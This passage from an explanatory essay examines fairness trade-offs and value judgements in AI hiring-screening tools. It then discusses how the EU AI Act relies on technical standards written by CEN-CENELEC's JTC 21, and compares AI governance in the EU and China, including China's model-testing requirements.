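| Unsuitable and invited | 100 | 40 |
| Share of invitations that are correct | 80% | 80% |
| Share of suitable applicants invited | 80% | 80% |
| Share of unsuitable applicants invited | 20% (100 of 500) | 5% (40 of 800) |

The last row shows that an unsuitable person in the first group is four times as likely to get an interview as an unsuitable person in the second. People in the second group could fairly complain that the tool gives the first group the benefit of the doubt.

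This follows from arithmetic. Let *s* be the share of a group that is suitable, *c* the share of invitations that are correct and *f* the share of suitable people whom the tool finds. In a group of *N* people, the tool correctly invites *Nsf*. For every correct invitation there are (1 − *c*)/*c* incorrect ones, so it wrongly invites *Nsf*(1 − *c*)/*c*. Dividing by the number of unsuitable people, *N*(1 − *s*), gives

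share of unsuitable people invited = *s*/(1 − *s*) × (1 − *c*)/*c* × *f*.

*Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) contains this identity in slightly different notation. If *c* and *f* are the same for both groups but *s* differs, the result must differ too, unless the tool makes no incorrect invitations or finds nobody suitable.

The company could equalise the last row only by giving up something else. It could invite 20% of unsuitable people in the second group as well and still find 80% of the suitable ones, but then only half of that group's invitations would be correct, and recruiters might learn to distrust them. Or it could invite only 5% of unsuitable people in the first group and keep 80% of invitations correct, but it would then find only 100 of that group's 500 suitable applicants.

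Chouldechova was writing about COMPAS, a tool that American courts use to estimate whether defendants will reoffend. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white defendants who did not reoffend to have been classed as high-risk. The tool's maker, Northpointe, replied that a high-risk rating was equally reliable for both groups. Both claims were broadly right, because 51% of black defendants and 39% of white defendants in the Florida data they were arguing about reoffended, and with that difference a tool that was equally reliable for both groups could not also have the same error rates for both.

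*Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) proves a related result about the scores themselves, before anyone sets a cut-off. The three conditions are that a score should mean the same thing in each group, the average score of suitable people should be the same in each group, and so should the average score of unsuitable people. All three can hold only if prediction is perfect or the groups contain equal shares of suitable people. They can nearly hold only if one of those cases nearly does. The theorem applies equally to human decision-makers, so an employer cannot avoid the trade-off by no longer using AI.

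Another measure of fairness is the "four-fifths rule" in official US guidelines from 1978. An employer may be at legal risk if it selects people from one group at less than four-fifths of the rate for the group with the highest rate. The tool in the example invites 50% of the first group and 20% of the second, so it falls well short. If it still invited 500 people from the first group, it would need to invite at least 400 from the second, at least half of whom would be labelled unsuitable. The American Psychological Association's principles for selecting staff explicitly reject the view that fairness requires equal outcomes.

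Raghavan and colleagues found that every vendor that made specific claims about fairness relied on equal outcomes and the four-fifths rule. *Fairness and Bias in Algorithmic Hiring* (2023) suggests that such measures are popular because lawyers, recruiters and executives can all understand them, and because the rule appears, at least superficially, to have a legal basis. These are sensible commercial reasons, but they do not show that equal outcomes are fairer than equal error rates.

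The choice of measure should also depend on how much one trusts the labels. If managers have been underrating the second group, perhaps 400 of its members are really suitable, and a tool that invites 200 people is much less fair than it appears in the table. That would be a good argument for equal invitation rates. Someone must also choose which groups to compare, and a company that checks only sex and race will not notice discrimination by caste.

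### Who may overrule the tool

A cut-off has little effect if managers can ignore it. *Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2015) studied 15 firms that introduced a test for applicants to low-skilled service jobs. Managers who appeared to hire against the test's recommendations ended up with worse staff on average. An early draft by the same researchers reported that testing made new employees stay about 15% longer, and concluded that firms could raise productivity by limiting managers' discretion.

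This is good evidence that managers who think they know better often do not. However, the draft measured the quality of a hire by how long the person stayed. By that measure, a manager who knowingly took a risk on someone with a troubled work history made a poor decision if that person left early. The value judgement is how much weight to give a manager's own reasons, which may be generous or prejudiced, against the benefits of applying the same rule to everyone.

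In practice, the power to overrule an AI system often works in one direction. A recruiter who opens the top twenty applications can easily reject any of them, but would have to search further down the list to find a good applicant ranked 300th.

### The argument that no algorithm could be value-free

In *Are Algorithms Value-Free?* (2024), the philosopher Gabbrielle Johnson argues that even a superhuman engineer, immune to commercial pressure, could not build a value-free algorithm. By contrast, 40% of respondents in a 2018 Pew Research Center survey thought that computer programs could make decisions without human bias. Johnson concentrates on how a program gets from data to conclusions, setting aside biased data and companies' reasons for building algorithms because most people accept that values affect those. The argument covers only programs that use real data and affect real people,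 so an imaginary algorithm that runs on invented numbers would not refute it.

Johnson starts from *underdetermination*, the fact that any set of data fits more than one conclusion. Suppose everyone who stayed with an employer for five years lived near the office and had no career gap. The records fit the theories that a short commute keeps people in a job and that unbroken service shows commitment, along with many others. A learning program has to favour some of these theories, so its designers have to add assumptions the data do not supply.

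Defenders of value-free science can accept this as long as the assumptions help to find the truth. The philosopher Thomas Kuhn listed accuracy, consistency, simplicity, breadth of scope and fruitfulness as grounds for choosing between theories. Philosophers call these *epistemic values*, or values that concern knowledge. On this view, an engineer may prefer a model because it is simpler, but not because it is better for carers.

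Johnson replies, drawing on the philosopher Helen Longino, that nobody can separate epistemic values cleanly from social ones. One reason is that choosing between epistemic values is partly a political decision. A scientist can prefer theories that agree with accepted ones, or prefer novel theories because the accepted ones have helped to keep women down. Another reason is that an epistemic value can reflect the prejudices of its surroundings. In 1992 American regulators approved the sleeping drug Ambien with the same recommended dose for men and women. Twenty years later, researchers found that women had been getting nearly twice as much as they should, which left many unfit to drive the next morning. Johnson attributes this to the original researchers' preference for a simple picture of the human body, which they based on men.

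The Ambien case is less decisive than it looks. A trial that tested how women's bodies processed the drug would have been more accurate as well as fairer, so even someone who cared only about the truth had good reason to run it.

Johnson's second argument is stronger and rests on inductive risk, Rudner's point that how much evidence is enough depends on how serious a mistake would be. Ratti and Russo (2024), in *Science and values*, trace the debate to the late 1940s and recount an example from the philosopher Heather Douglas, who revived the argument in 2000. A scientist must decide whether a study shows that an air pollutant is toxic. Wrongly calling it toxic would lead to needless regulation, and wrongly calling it safe would damage people's health. The scientist must weigh these harms against each other to decide how much evidence is enough.

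Johnson applies this to a program that recognises human shapes. An accuracy of 70% would be tolerable if the program switched on the lights in an office, but not if it stopped a self-driving car from hitting pedestrians. The cut-off formula requires the same kind of judgement, because someone must supply *a* and *b* before it can be used. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) notes that the view that science should be value-free appears to have lost ground among philosophers since 2000, though it still has defenders.

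### Reporting only probabilities

One reply, usually credited to the philosopher Richard Jeffrey, is that scientists should report how probable each hypothesis is, rather than accept or reject it, and let others decide what to do. A screening tool could likewise report a 30% chance that an applicant is suitable and leave the decision to the employer. The cut-off formula gives this reply some support, since the model supplies *p* but not *a* or *b*.

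Rudner had anticipated Jeffrey's reply. He argued that reporting a probability of 30% means accepting the hypothesis that the probability is 30%, which could itself be wrong. Jeffrey's defenders answer that a probability merely expresses a degree of confidence, so reporting it does not involve accepting anything. Johnson grants that this might be truer of computers than of scientists, because a computer may come closer to an ideal reasoner. But most programs in use also classify people, and their makers sell them for that purpose. There is evidence too that risk scores influence judges who are officially free to ignore them.

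Even a purely scientific conclusion about a model can carry risks. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) discusses a research challenge to predict people's life outcomes, whose scores suggested that these outcomes are only weakly predictable. If researchers wrongly accept that conclusion, governments may miss the chance to target help better. If they wrongly reject it, governments may waste money on algorithms that harm the people they were meant to help. Researchers have to weigh these risks when they decide what to conclude from the scores.

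Jeffrey's reply does move one judgement out of the model. If the company reports honest probabilities and each employer chooses a cut-off, the company doesn't decide how many wasted interviews a missed applicant is worth. But the employer still has to decide, and that decision is part of the application. Someone also has to decide whether "suitable" means staying for two years or selling a lot before the tool can report that an applicant has a 30% chance of being suitable.

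### Choices that rest on reasons about truth

Tom Sterkenburg, in *Values in Machine Learning* (2025), agrees that values inevitably affect the design of learning algorithms, but thinks Johnson's argument from underdetermination is hasty. Machine learning textbooks give many reasons for choosing one method over another, many of which concern how to reach accurate conclusions. Sterkenburg wants those reasons examined before anyone concludes that values account for everything.

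To locate the value judgements in an AI system, it helps to distinguish the *learning algorithm*, the procedure that produces a model from data, from the finished model. Cut-offs and fairness tests concern the finished model. The learning algorithm consists of a general rule for learning and some assumptions about the subject.

A common general rule is to take a limited collection of possible models and pick the one that makes the fewest mistakes on the training data. Mathematicians have proved that if the collection is limited enough and the training cases are independent draws from the same source as future cases, then with enough data the rule will very probably pick a model almost as accurate as the best in the collection. An engineer in any country can rely on that proof, but its conditions may fail. For example, an employer's past applicants may differ from its future ones, and Sterkenburg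 concedes that theorists assume otherwise partly because it makes the mathematics easier.

To illustrate assumptions about the subject, Sterkenburg uses a program from 1989 that read handwritten digits in American postal codes. Its designers, led by Yann LeCun, reasoned that a feature worth detecting in one part of an image is probably worth detecting in another, and arranged the network accordingly. The data alone did not determine this choice, so the assumption helped to fill the gap left by underdetermination. They made the assumption because they believed it was true of shapes, and it would be odd to call that belief a social value.

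This is a good objection to the claim that social values must fill the gap when the data are not enough, because factual beliefs can fill it too. Johnson could ask what justifies those beliefs, and then what justifies that justification. Sterkenburg answers that social values would not end this regress either. If they did, they would have solved the old philosophical problem of how past experience can justify any prediction.

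Sterkenburg concedes that LeCun's team could not directly minimise the number of misread digits, because their training method needed a smoother measure of error. The measure they chose was convenient but not clearly the best guide to the truth. Someone also had to decide that mail from one post office in Buffalo was representative enough, and that automatic reading of postal codes was worth having. Sterkenburg doubts that anyone can fully separate the design of the learning algorithm from such decisions. Sterkenburg largely sets aside the argument from inductive risk, while noting that philosophers generally regard it as the strongest.

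### How much of the argument survives

Underdetermination means that designers need assumptions, but not all of these are moral or political. Some are beliefs about the world. Others are matters of convenience, which count as values only in the broad sense that a chess programmer's attitude to draws does. For example, most applicants will have no reason to care if an engineer picks one training method because it runs faster on the company's computers.

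The argument from inductive risk holds up much better, at least for applications that sort people. Any such application will sometimes select people it should reject and reject people it should select, and whoever sets it up has to accept some mix of the two mistakes. They also have to decide what the tool should look for. Neither decision depends on how the program learns, so both will remain as models improve. Perfect prediction would remove only the first. An employer who could predict perfectly who will stay for two years would still have to decide whether staying is what matters. This supports the claim that nobody could build a screening tool without making value judgements, and it does not require Johnson's more contentious claim about epistemic values.

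Facts still matter after people have made these judgements. Suppose an employer decides that a suitable applicant is one who will stay for two years. If reliable records show that people with career gaps stay as long as everyone else, marking them down is a mistake. If they leave slightly sooner on average, the employer has to decide whether a small difference between groups justifies rejecting an individual who might have stayed for twenty years.

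## How principles are turned into technical standards

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires companies that make tools for screening job applicants to look for bias in their data, but it leaves most of the detail to technical standards. The Act therefore gives employers only limited help in weighing a small difference between groups against one applicant's chances. The committees of experts who write the standards make many of the value judgements needed to turn the phrase "human-centric" into a test an engineer can run.

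### From the AI Act to a test

One purpose of the Act, under Article 1, is to promote "human-centric and trustworthy" AI. Nobody could test a screening tool against that phrase alone, so later articles set specific duties for high-risk systems. The European Commission's *AI Act*, an online guide to the law, lists CV-sorting software for recruitment among these systems. Most of the duties fall on the *provider*, here the company that develops and sells the tool. The employer who uses it is the *deployer*.

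Article 10 requires the provider to examine its data for biases that could harm people's health, safety or fundamental rights, or lead to unlawful discrimination, and to take appropriate measures to detect, prevent and mitigate them. This is much more specific than "human-centric", but an engineer would still need to know how to measure bias and how much is acceptable.

Since 1985, EU product laws have generally set out only "essential requirements" and left the technical details to *harmonised standards*, which European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. *The European approach to regulating AI through technical standards* (Gornet and Maxwell, 2024) explains that the EU developed this system for product safety, and that the AI Act is the first attempt to use it to protect fundamental rights. A laboratory can measure the lead in a toy's paint, and most people will agree that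 less is better, but there is no comparable instrument for measuring discrimination.

In May 2023, before the Act was final, the Commission asked CEN and CENELEC, two private associations of national standards bodies, for standards on ten subjects. *Standardised bias?* (Davis and Schmidt, 2025) reports that one subject was the quality of datasets, including "procedures for detecting and addressing biases and potential for proxy discrimination". Proxy discrimination means using a feature that looks harmless but stands in for a protected one. For example, a career gap can stand in for motherhood.

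The work went to JTC 21, a joint committee that CEN and CENELEC had set up in 2021. Its experts join through their national standards body, such as DIN in Germany, and may work for a company, a university, a public authority or themselves. Once they finish a draft, anyone can comment on it through a national body, and then the national bodies vote on it.

The European Commission reviews the resulting standards. In a reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, it said that a standard should leave no room for arbitrary choices, contain reproducible tests, and avoid interpreting the law. It is hard to see how a standard on bias could meet all three criteria. Setting a limit on the acceptable difference between groups would mean interpreting the AI Act, and omitting the limit would leave each provider to choose its own.

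If the Commission is satisfied, it cites the standard in the Official Journal, where the EU publishes its laws. A provider that follows the standard then gets a *presumption of conformity*, meaning that the authorities assume its product meets the legal requirements the standard covers. The European Parliament or a member state can still object, and the Commission can then restrict or withdraw the citation.

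Providers don't have to use a harmonised standard, but a provider that doesn't must show by other means that its product meets the Act. Gornet and Maxwell consider this so much harder that the standards are almost obligatory in practice. The standards also matter because the Act lets the provider of a screening tool assess its own product. No outside inspector has to see the tool before the company signs a declaration and adds the CE mark, which lets a product circulate freely in the EU. The presumption of conformity covers only the AI Act, so a rejected applicant could still sue the employer under equality law.

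### What the Act leaves to standard writers

*Value-Laden Areas for Standardisation in the AI Act*, by Michael Veale of University College London, goes through the Commission's 2021 proposal article by article and lists the choices that standard writers would have to make. The EU later changed some of the proposal's wording but left most of those choices open.

| Subject | Proposal (2021) | Act as adopted (2024) | Left open for the screening tool |
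|---|---|---|---|
| Remaining risk (Article 9) | "judged acceptable" | "judged to be acceptable" | Acceptable to whom? |
| Data (Article 10) | "representative" | "sufficiently representative" | How many applicants from each group? |
| Human oversight (Article 14) | overseers "fully understand" the system | overseers "properly understand" it | When should the tool warn the recruiter? |
| Accuracy (Article 15) | "appropriate level" | "appropriate level" | Which measure, and how low is too low? |

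Article 9 requires providers to identify risks, reduce them and ensure that any remaining risk is acceptable. Veale asks whether a standard would cover risks to communities as well as individuals, and whether it would require assessors to talk to the people affected. An assessor who considered only individuals could miss a pattern of low scores for a linguistic minority. Veale also points out that languages, institutions and cultures differ within the EU, so a team in Munich may not know how applicants in Lisbon usually describe their achievements.

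The word "sufficiently" in Article 10 makes the duty more realistic but requires another judgement. If the company tests its tool on 1,000 past applications and 2% come from the minority, the test includes only 20 minority applicants. A single invitation changes that group's invitation rate by five percentage points, so an apparent bias could easily be due to chance. With 10,000 applications, the test would include 200 minority applicants, and a single invitation would change the rate by half a percentage point. More records cost money and may require the company to hold more sensitive information about applicants. How many records are enough depends on how bad it would be to miss a real bias, so this is another case of inductive risk.

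Article 10 also covers the assumptions behind the data. Veale gives the example of assuming that school grades measure achievement, which they don't always do. A screening company makes a similar assumption when it uses managers' reviews to measure suitability. Veale asks who should judge whether such an assumption is relevant: the provider, the user, the people affected or researchers in the field. In Veale's view, measuring bias is only the most visible of the value-laden tasks that the Act gives to standard writers.

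Veale asks how unsure a system should be before it alerts the person overseeing it, and whether 80% confidence would justify a red warning. If a hiring tool's probabilities are reliable, it will be wrong about one in five of the applicants it classifies with 80% confidence. That error rate may be tolerable when a recruiter is choosing whom to telephone, but not when the tool sends rejections automatically. A standards body makes a value judgement if it sets the threshold, but Veale argues that it is not really setting a standard if it leaves the threshold to providers.

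Article 15 requires providers to declare how accurate their systems are, but sets no minimum. Since a tool can score well on accuracy and still miss every suitable applicant, a standard would have to specify which measures count and whether providers must report them for each group. It would also have to specify whether a test on old records is enough or whether providers must test the tool with recruiters, who may use it in ways its engineers did not foresee.

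These gaps are not necessarily mistakes, because the same articles apply to exam scoring, credit scoring and recruitment, and no single accuracy figure would make sense for all of them. Someone has to fill in the details for each use, and the EU could hardly pass a new law every time testing methods improved. But filling in these details can also mean deciding which job applicants get an interview.

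### What a standard on bias could require

Davis and Schmidt report that by mid-2025 JTC 21 had approved a technical report on data quality and a technical specification on unwanted bias, which it took from ISO. Neither is a harmonised standard, and both avoid the contested question of what bias is. The committee was still drafting a document on concepts, measures and requirements for managing bias. Davis and Schmidt see a risk that the committee will write something too vague to guide anyone, or too prescriptive to suit many different systems and societies.

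The committee has to choose how the standard will measure fairness. If it adopted the American four-fifths rule, a screening tool that invites 50% of one group and 20% of another would fail, because 20% is less than four-fifths of 50%. If it measured the share of invitations that are correct, the same tool would pass as long as that share was equally high in both groups. Both tests are reproducible, since any laboratory with the same records would get the same figures. But no tool can satisfy every measure of fairness when the groups differ, so in picking one measure the committee also decides which group's complaint to take seriously.

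A standard could instead require the provider to report several measures and set no pass mark. Employers and regulators would learn that the second group's invitation rate is two-fifths of the first group's, but would have to decide for themselves how to respond. Or the standard could ask the provider to choose a measure and write down its reasons. That would suit more kinds of system, but a provider that already knew its results could choose a measure its tool passed.

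The more precisely a standard specifies what an inspector should check, the more of the value judgement its writers have already made. This precision has an advantage for applicants, who could at least find out what the judgement was and object to it.

### The position at the end of 2026

CEN and CENELEC have taken much longer to write the standards than the EU expected. They missed a first deadline in April 2025 and an extended one in August 2025, according to the European Parliament research service's timeline, *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026). The Commission reviewed all the drafts in February 2025 and found problems with the requirements' level of detail and with how the standards fitted together.

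The EU's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the "Digital Omnibus on AI", postponed the duties for screening tools and most other stand-alone high-risk systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, partly because the standards were missing. High-risk systems inside regulated products, such as machinery, have until 2 August 2028. The regulation's official text records the Parliament's position on 16 June 2026 and the Council's decision on 29 June, so the adoption date of 29 May in the Parliament's timeline appears to be a mistake. The regulation is dated 8 July and was published on 24 July.

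The Commission had proposed linking the start of the duties to the readiness of the standards and other support. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a briefing by the law firm A&O Shearman, explains that the final text sets fixed dates instead. The duties will therefore begin in December 2027 even if JTC 21 has not finished the standards. *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026), by the legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo, argues that the EU has only given itself more time. Raposo's main complaint is that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, but the point about time applies equally to the standards.

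Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (2026) reports that on 19 October 2026 the Commission announced the citation of the Act's first harmonised standard, EN 18286:2026, in the Official Journal. The standard covers quality management, meaning how a provider organises its work, including who is responsible for testing and what records they keep. The other standards the Commission requested, including those on data and bias, were still in development that month. In December 2026, the company behind the screening tool can therefore follow a harmonised standard to make sure somebody checks for bias, but has no harmonised standard for what that person should measure.

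The European Commission considered ISO/IEC 42001, an existing international standard for managing AI within an organisation, and ruled it unsuitable for the EU AI Act's requirement on quality management. It found that the two management systems differ fundamentally in their purpose and in what they mean by "risk". The Act defines risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity. ISO's management standards define it more broadly as the effect of uncertainty, so an organisation could count the loss of a big customer as a risk alongside the unfair rejection of an applicant.

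If the remaining standards are late or poor, the Act allows the Commission to adopt its own *common specifications*, which would also give a presumption of conformity. The Commission told the Ombudsman that it was not planning any at that stage, though it might issue guidance. It said it would reconsider if CEN and CENELEC delivered standards that did not meet the Act's requirements.

### Standards that describe a process

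A standard can also give developers a process for identifying which values matter without prescribing which ones to adopt. The best-known example is ISO/IEC/IEEE 24748-7000 (2022), a "standard model process for addressing ethical concerns during system design". The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, a professional association, first published it as IEEE 7000 in 2021.

A development team that follows the standard first describes where and how people will use the system, and whom it will affect. The team then asks stakeholders what matters to them. Some questions concern the benefits and harms they expect, and others draw on theories of duty and virtue or on the region's ethical traditions. The team ranks the resulting values, turns them into requirements and designs the system to meet them. It keeps records throughout so that someone can later trace a product feature to the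 value behind it.

For the screening tool, the company might consult recruiters, recent applicants and an organisation for carers. If the carers said the tool should respect time spent looking after a relative, the company could turn this into a requirement that a career gap for care must not lower a score. Engineers can test this directly, for example by adding a two-year gap for care to each of 500 applications, changing nothing else, and checking that no score falls.

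Another company could follow the same process in good faith and reach the opposite result. Its stakeholders might care most about rewarding unbroken service, so its tool would deduct points for the gap. An auditor could confirm that both companies had consulted people and kept records, but would have no grounds in the standard for preferring one tool to the other. The result also depends on whom the company invites and who decides the ranking, since a provider could listen to the carers and still put speed first.

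A standard that requires companies to consult stakeholders is not entirely neutral, because it assumes that those people's views should count. Still, several countries can accept that assumption much more easily than a fixed ranking of values. The process also brings judgements into the open before the product exists, when they are easier to change.

Gornet and Maxwell give another reason to prefer standards of this kind for some purposes. They argue that no technical standard can certify that a system respects fundamental rights, because a court has to decide whether someone has violated a right based on the circumstances. They think standards can still encourage good practice. They seem right about the final legal question, but courts still need sound measurements. A court that hears an applicant's discrimination claim, for example, will want to know how often the tool invited people from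 each group. ISO/IEC/IEEE 24748-7000 is not a harmonised standard for the AI Act, so a company that follows it gains experience and records but no presumption of conformity.

### Who should write the standards

*Bias baked in* (2025), by the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory, argues that defining bias or fairness "is not simply a technical matter" and that industry dominates the committees that do it. According to the group's figures for JTC 21, reported by Euronews (2025), 55% of the committee's 143 members represented companies (54) or consultancies (24), and 9% represented civil society.

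The Commission, by contrast, cites a March 2025 questionnaire in which civil society, public authorities, academics and independent experts together made up more than half of the committee's experts. The two counts may differ because they classify people differently. A consultant, for example, could well describe themselves as independent. Outsiders cannot easily check the classifications because the questionnaire results are on a platform that requires a login, and the member list there gives only the national body that appointed each expert. Under the code of conduct, participants also may not reveal other participants' identities or employers without consent.

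The number of participants from each group is a poor guide to its influence. An organisation for small businesses leads the working group that drafts the standards on risk and quality management, the European Trade Union Confederation leads a group on inclusiveness, and a consumer organisation has experts in every working group. The EU gives them grants, including an average of €1.37 million a year to the consumer organisation for all its work on standards. Even so, the Commission acknowledges that the length and cost of the process make it hard for such organisations to take part. A large technology company can pay an engineer to attend meetings for three years, which few carers' charities could afford.

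Access to the texts is also disputed. Standards bodies normally sell their standards, but in 2016 the EU's Court of Justice held that harmonised standards form part of EU law, and in 2024 it ruled that there was an overriding public interest in disclosing them. The Commission argues that the 2024 ruling does not cover drafts and minutes, because a standard has no legal effect until the Official Journal cites it and because disclosure would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC. The public can comment on a finished draft but cannot see the committee's earlier discussions, which they would need to understand why it chose one measure of bias over another.

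The case for the present system rests largely on expertise. The Commission says that turning legal requirements into specifications takes highly technical people with industry experience, and that companies are the main users of those specifications. It rejects applying the conflict-of-interest rules for its own expert groups to standard-setting, because they would exclude anyone whose employer provides AI systems. Davis and Schmidt add that standards bodies can respond to new technology faster than legislators can, and that following an agreed standard gives providers legal certainty. Applicants also benefit, because a test can protect them only if companies are able to carry it out.

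Technical expertise is a better reason to leave some choices to a standards committee than others. A statistician is needed to determine how many applications a company must test before a five-point gap between groups is statistically meaningful, but has no special authority on whether a real gap of that size is fair. An engineer at a company that sells screening tools has a financial interest in the answer. Consensus is meant to correct for such interests, but it can only balance the interests of those who take part. Davis and Schmidt doubt that people with such different interests can reach a consensus on bias, and they think a committee that settles the matter without one arguably lacks the legitimacy to do so.

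The European Commission says that it may check whether a standard follows the proper procedure and matches the AI Act, but may not otherwise interfere with its technical content. Where the Act asks only for an "appropriate" level of accuracy, a wide range of figures would satisfy it, so the Commission would probably have to accept whichever figure in that range the standards committee chose.

Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the European Ombudsman in July 2025. In April 2026 the Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho (2026), asked to discuss whether the European Commission had legal means to require more openness from the standards bodies. Her decision of 25 November found no maladministration, according to the European Ombudsman's summary, *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026). Anjinho accepted that the Commission had reviewed the substance of the standards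 bodies' work and taken concrete steps to hold them to account, but encouraged it to press them to be more transparent. The Ombudsman published this request, which she cannot enforce, on 27 November in *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026).

If the committee published its minutes and its experts' affiliations, outsiders could see who argued for which test of bias, and the committee would lose little expertise, though job applicants would still have no vote. For the few figures that largely determine who gets an interview, the EU could have engineers specify how to measure a gap between groups and elected legislators decide how large a gap the law allows.

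## What "human-centric" means in different countries' rules

If elected legislators decided how large a gap between groups the law allows, the limit would probably differ between countries, because governments disagree about what AI is for. Most governments say they aim to serve people, but what they mean depends on whom their rules protect, which values the rules name, and who decides when those values conflict.

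| | Whom the rules protect | Values they name | Who decides conflicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | People whom AI affects | Dignity and other fundamental rights, safety, democracy | Regulators, then courts |
| China | The state, the public and individuals | Core socialist values, non-discrimination, accuracy | Government departments |
| US federal purchasing | Agencies and the people who use their AI | Truthfulness, ideological neutrality | The agency that buys the model |
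| Japan | Citizens and the economy | Dignity, diversity, sustainability | Mostly companies, with official guidance |
| South Korea | Users and people seriously affected | Dignity, rights, competitiveness | The science ministry, then courts |
| India | People in general | Trust, fairness, innovation | Existing regulators |
| African Union | Africans and their communities | Dignity, inclusion, development | Member states |

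The rules also differ in legal force. The EU, Chinese and South Korean rules bind companies, while the American order binds only federal agencies and, through contracts, their suppliers. Japan's law sets no penalties for companies, and India's guidelines and the African Union's strategy are not law.

### The European Union

In the EU, "human-centric" mainly means respecting the rights of the individual. Article 1 of the AI Act ties the phrase to the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, which begins by declaring human dignity inviolable. The article also covers health, safety, democracy, the rule of law and environmental protection. The Act's other aims are to improve the EU's internal market and support innovation.

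When an employer uses a screening tool, the applicant is the person who most needs protection. The EU AI Act requires employers to tell applicants when a high-risk system is helping to make decisions about them, and a rejected applicant can ask what part the system played. The Act also bans most systems that infer emotions at work, and the European Commission's guidance applies the ban to recruitment. A company therefore cannot sell European employers a tool that scores how excited an applicant sounds about the job, even if recruiters like it and it predicts performance well.

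Other conflicts have to be judged case by case. The Charter allows laws to limit most rights if the limit is proportionate and leaves the essence of the right intact. For example, checking the tool for religious bias can conflict with applicants' privacy. The Act lets the company use data about religion for this purpose only under strict conditions. If an applicant thinks the company broke those conditions, a regulator can investigate, and courts make the final decision.

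Wa Nkongolo (2026), in *Pluralism in AI Governance*, describes the EU's approach as rights-based and precautionary, and argues that the AI Act's fundamental rights impact assessment turns human dignity into a regulatory threshold. This fairly describes the Act's intentions but overstates the assessment's reach, because the duty to carry one out falls mainly on public bodies, private providers of public services, and some banks and insurers. An ordinary private employer can use an AI tool to screen job applicants without one.

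### China's generative AI measures

The Chinese central government's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) are meant to protect more than individuals. Under Article 1, their aims include preserving national security and the public interest, and protecting the lawful rights of citizens, companies and other organisations.

Article 4 requires providers to "uphold the Core Socialist Values". These are twelve values the Communist Party adopted in 2012, including prosperity, democracy, equality, patriotism and honesty. The Measures do not define them, but the same clause prohibits content that incites subversion, harms the nation's image, or undermines national unity and social stability. Another clause requires providers to prevent discrimination when they design algorithms, select training data and run their services.

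The Chinese list of grounds of discrimination is similar to the one in the EU's Charter. Both include sex, race, religion and age, and neither includes career gaps. The Chinese list also covers occupation and the region a person comes from, while the Charter also covers political opinion and sexual orientation.

The Measures apply only to services that generate text, images or other content for the public in mainland China. A tool that a personnel department uses internally to score job applications probably falls outside them. If the company added a chatbot to answer applicants' questions, the Measures would probably apply, and the company would be responsible for what the chatbot wrote about both the vacancy and China.

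Government departments decide what the values require. At least seven share supervision, including those for internet information, public security and education. Providers must explain their training data and algorithms to inspectors on request, and services that could influence public opinion need a security assessment. If a foreign service breaks the rules, the internet regulator can have other bodies block it by technical means. Users may complain to these departments. The Measures do not rank the values for cases where they conflict, such as when an accurate answer would harm the nation's image.

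### How China tests for its values

China has gone further than the EU in quantifying its principles. *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025), issued by the State Administration for Market Regulation and the Standardization Administration of China, took effect in November 2025 and lists 31 risks. Eight are listed under socialist core values, and nine concern discrimination. The rest cover commercial violations, other people's rights, and accuracy and reliability in sensitive services such as medicine.

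The eight risks under socialist core values include subversion, separatism, terrorism, ethnic hatred, pornography and harmful falsehoods. None corresponds closely to honesty or friendship, two of the twelve values. This is understandable, because a tester can recognise a call to overthrow the government more easily than a lack of friendliness. As a result, "upholding" the values in a testing laboratory largely means avoiding a list of prohibited content.

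A provider must build a bank of at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 risks, with at least 50 questions for each political or discrimination risk and at least 20 for each of the others. Testers draw at least 1,000 questions and check the model's answers, and at least 90% of the answers must contain none of the risks. The model must also refuse at least 95% of the questions from a second bank, which contains questions it should not answer.

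A third bank tests whether the model answers questions about China's political system, culture, history and heroic martyrs, along with subjects such as gender and health. The model may refuse no more than 5% of them, so the provider cannot pass by making it avoid politics altogether. The provider has to train it to discuss the political system in an acceptable way, which requires more detailed judgements than a ban.

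The pass mark itself reflects a value judgement because it pools all the risks. Suppose a provider's bank has 2,000 questions, 450 of them about discrimination. A random sample of 1,000 would contain about 225 of those. The model could give discriminatory answers to 100 of them, or about 44%, and still score 90% overall if it made no other mistakes. A separate pass mark for each risk would prevent this but require more testing.

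The standard also requires providers to bring answers closer to "common scientific knowledge and mainstream perception". Scientific knowledge and mainstream perception usually agree. Where they differ, or where the public is divided, the standard gives no rule for choosing a view, so the tester has to decide which one counts as mainstream.

The organisations that the State Administration for Market Regulation and the Standardization Administration of China list as drafters of the standard include Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei, DeepSeek, several universities and a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security, but no trade union or consumer group. The standard is formally a recommendation, but according to its introduction it supports the registration and testing of services, which gives providers a good reason to follow it. The editors of the English translation doubt how far the authorities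 can enforce the stricter requirements in such a competitive industry.

### China's later rules

More recent Chinese rules use language closer to Europe's. Geopolitechs' *China Issues New Rules on AI Ethics Review and Support* translates measures that ten government agencies issued in spring 2026. The measures cover AI research and development that may pose risks to "human dignity", public order, health or the environment, and their first listed principle is promoting human well-being.

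Universities and companies that do such work must set up ethics committees. A committee asks, among other things, whether a project has social value, whether its designers have taken steps against bias, and whether users can intervene in the system's operation. It normally has 30 days to approve the project, reject it or demand changes. Projects on a government list then go to a group of experts organised by officials, and the committee bases its final decision on their opinion. The law firm Latham & Watkins notes that expert review applies to certain high-risk activities that affect people's behaviour, emotions or health.

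The people behind a project can appeal if the committee rejects it, but the procedure offers no similar appeal to people whom the finished system may affect. For example, if the committee approved a company's new method for ranking job applicants, a carers' group could not contest the decision.

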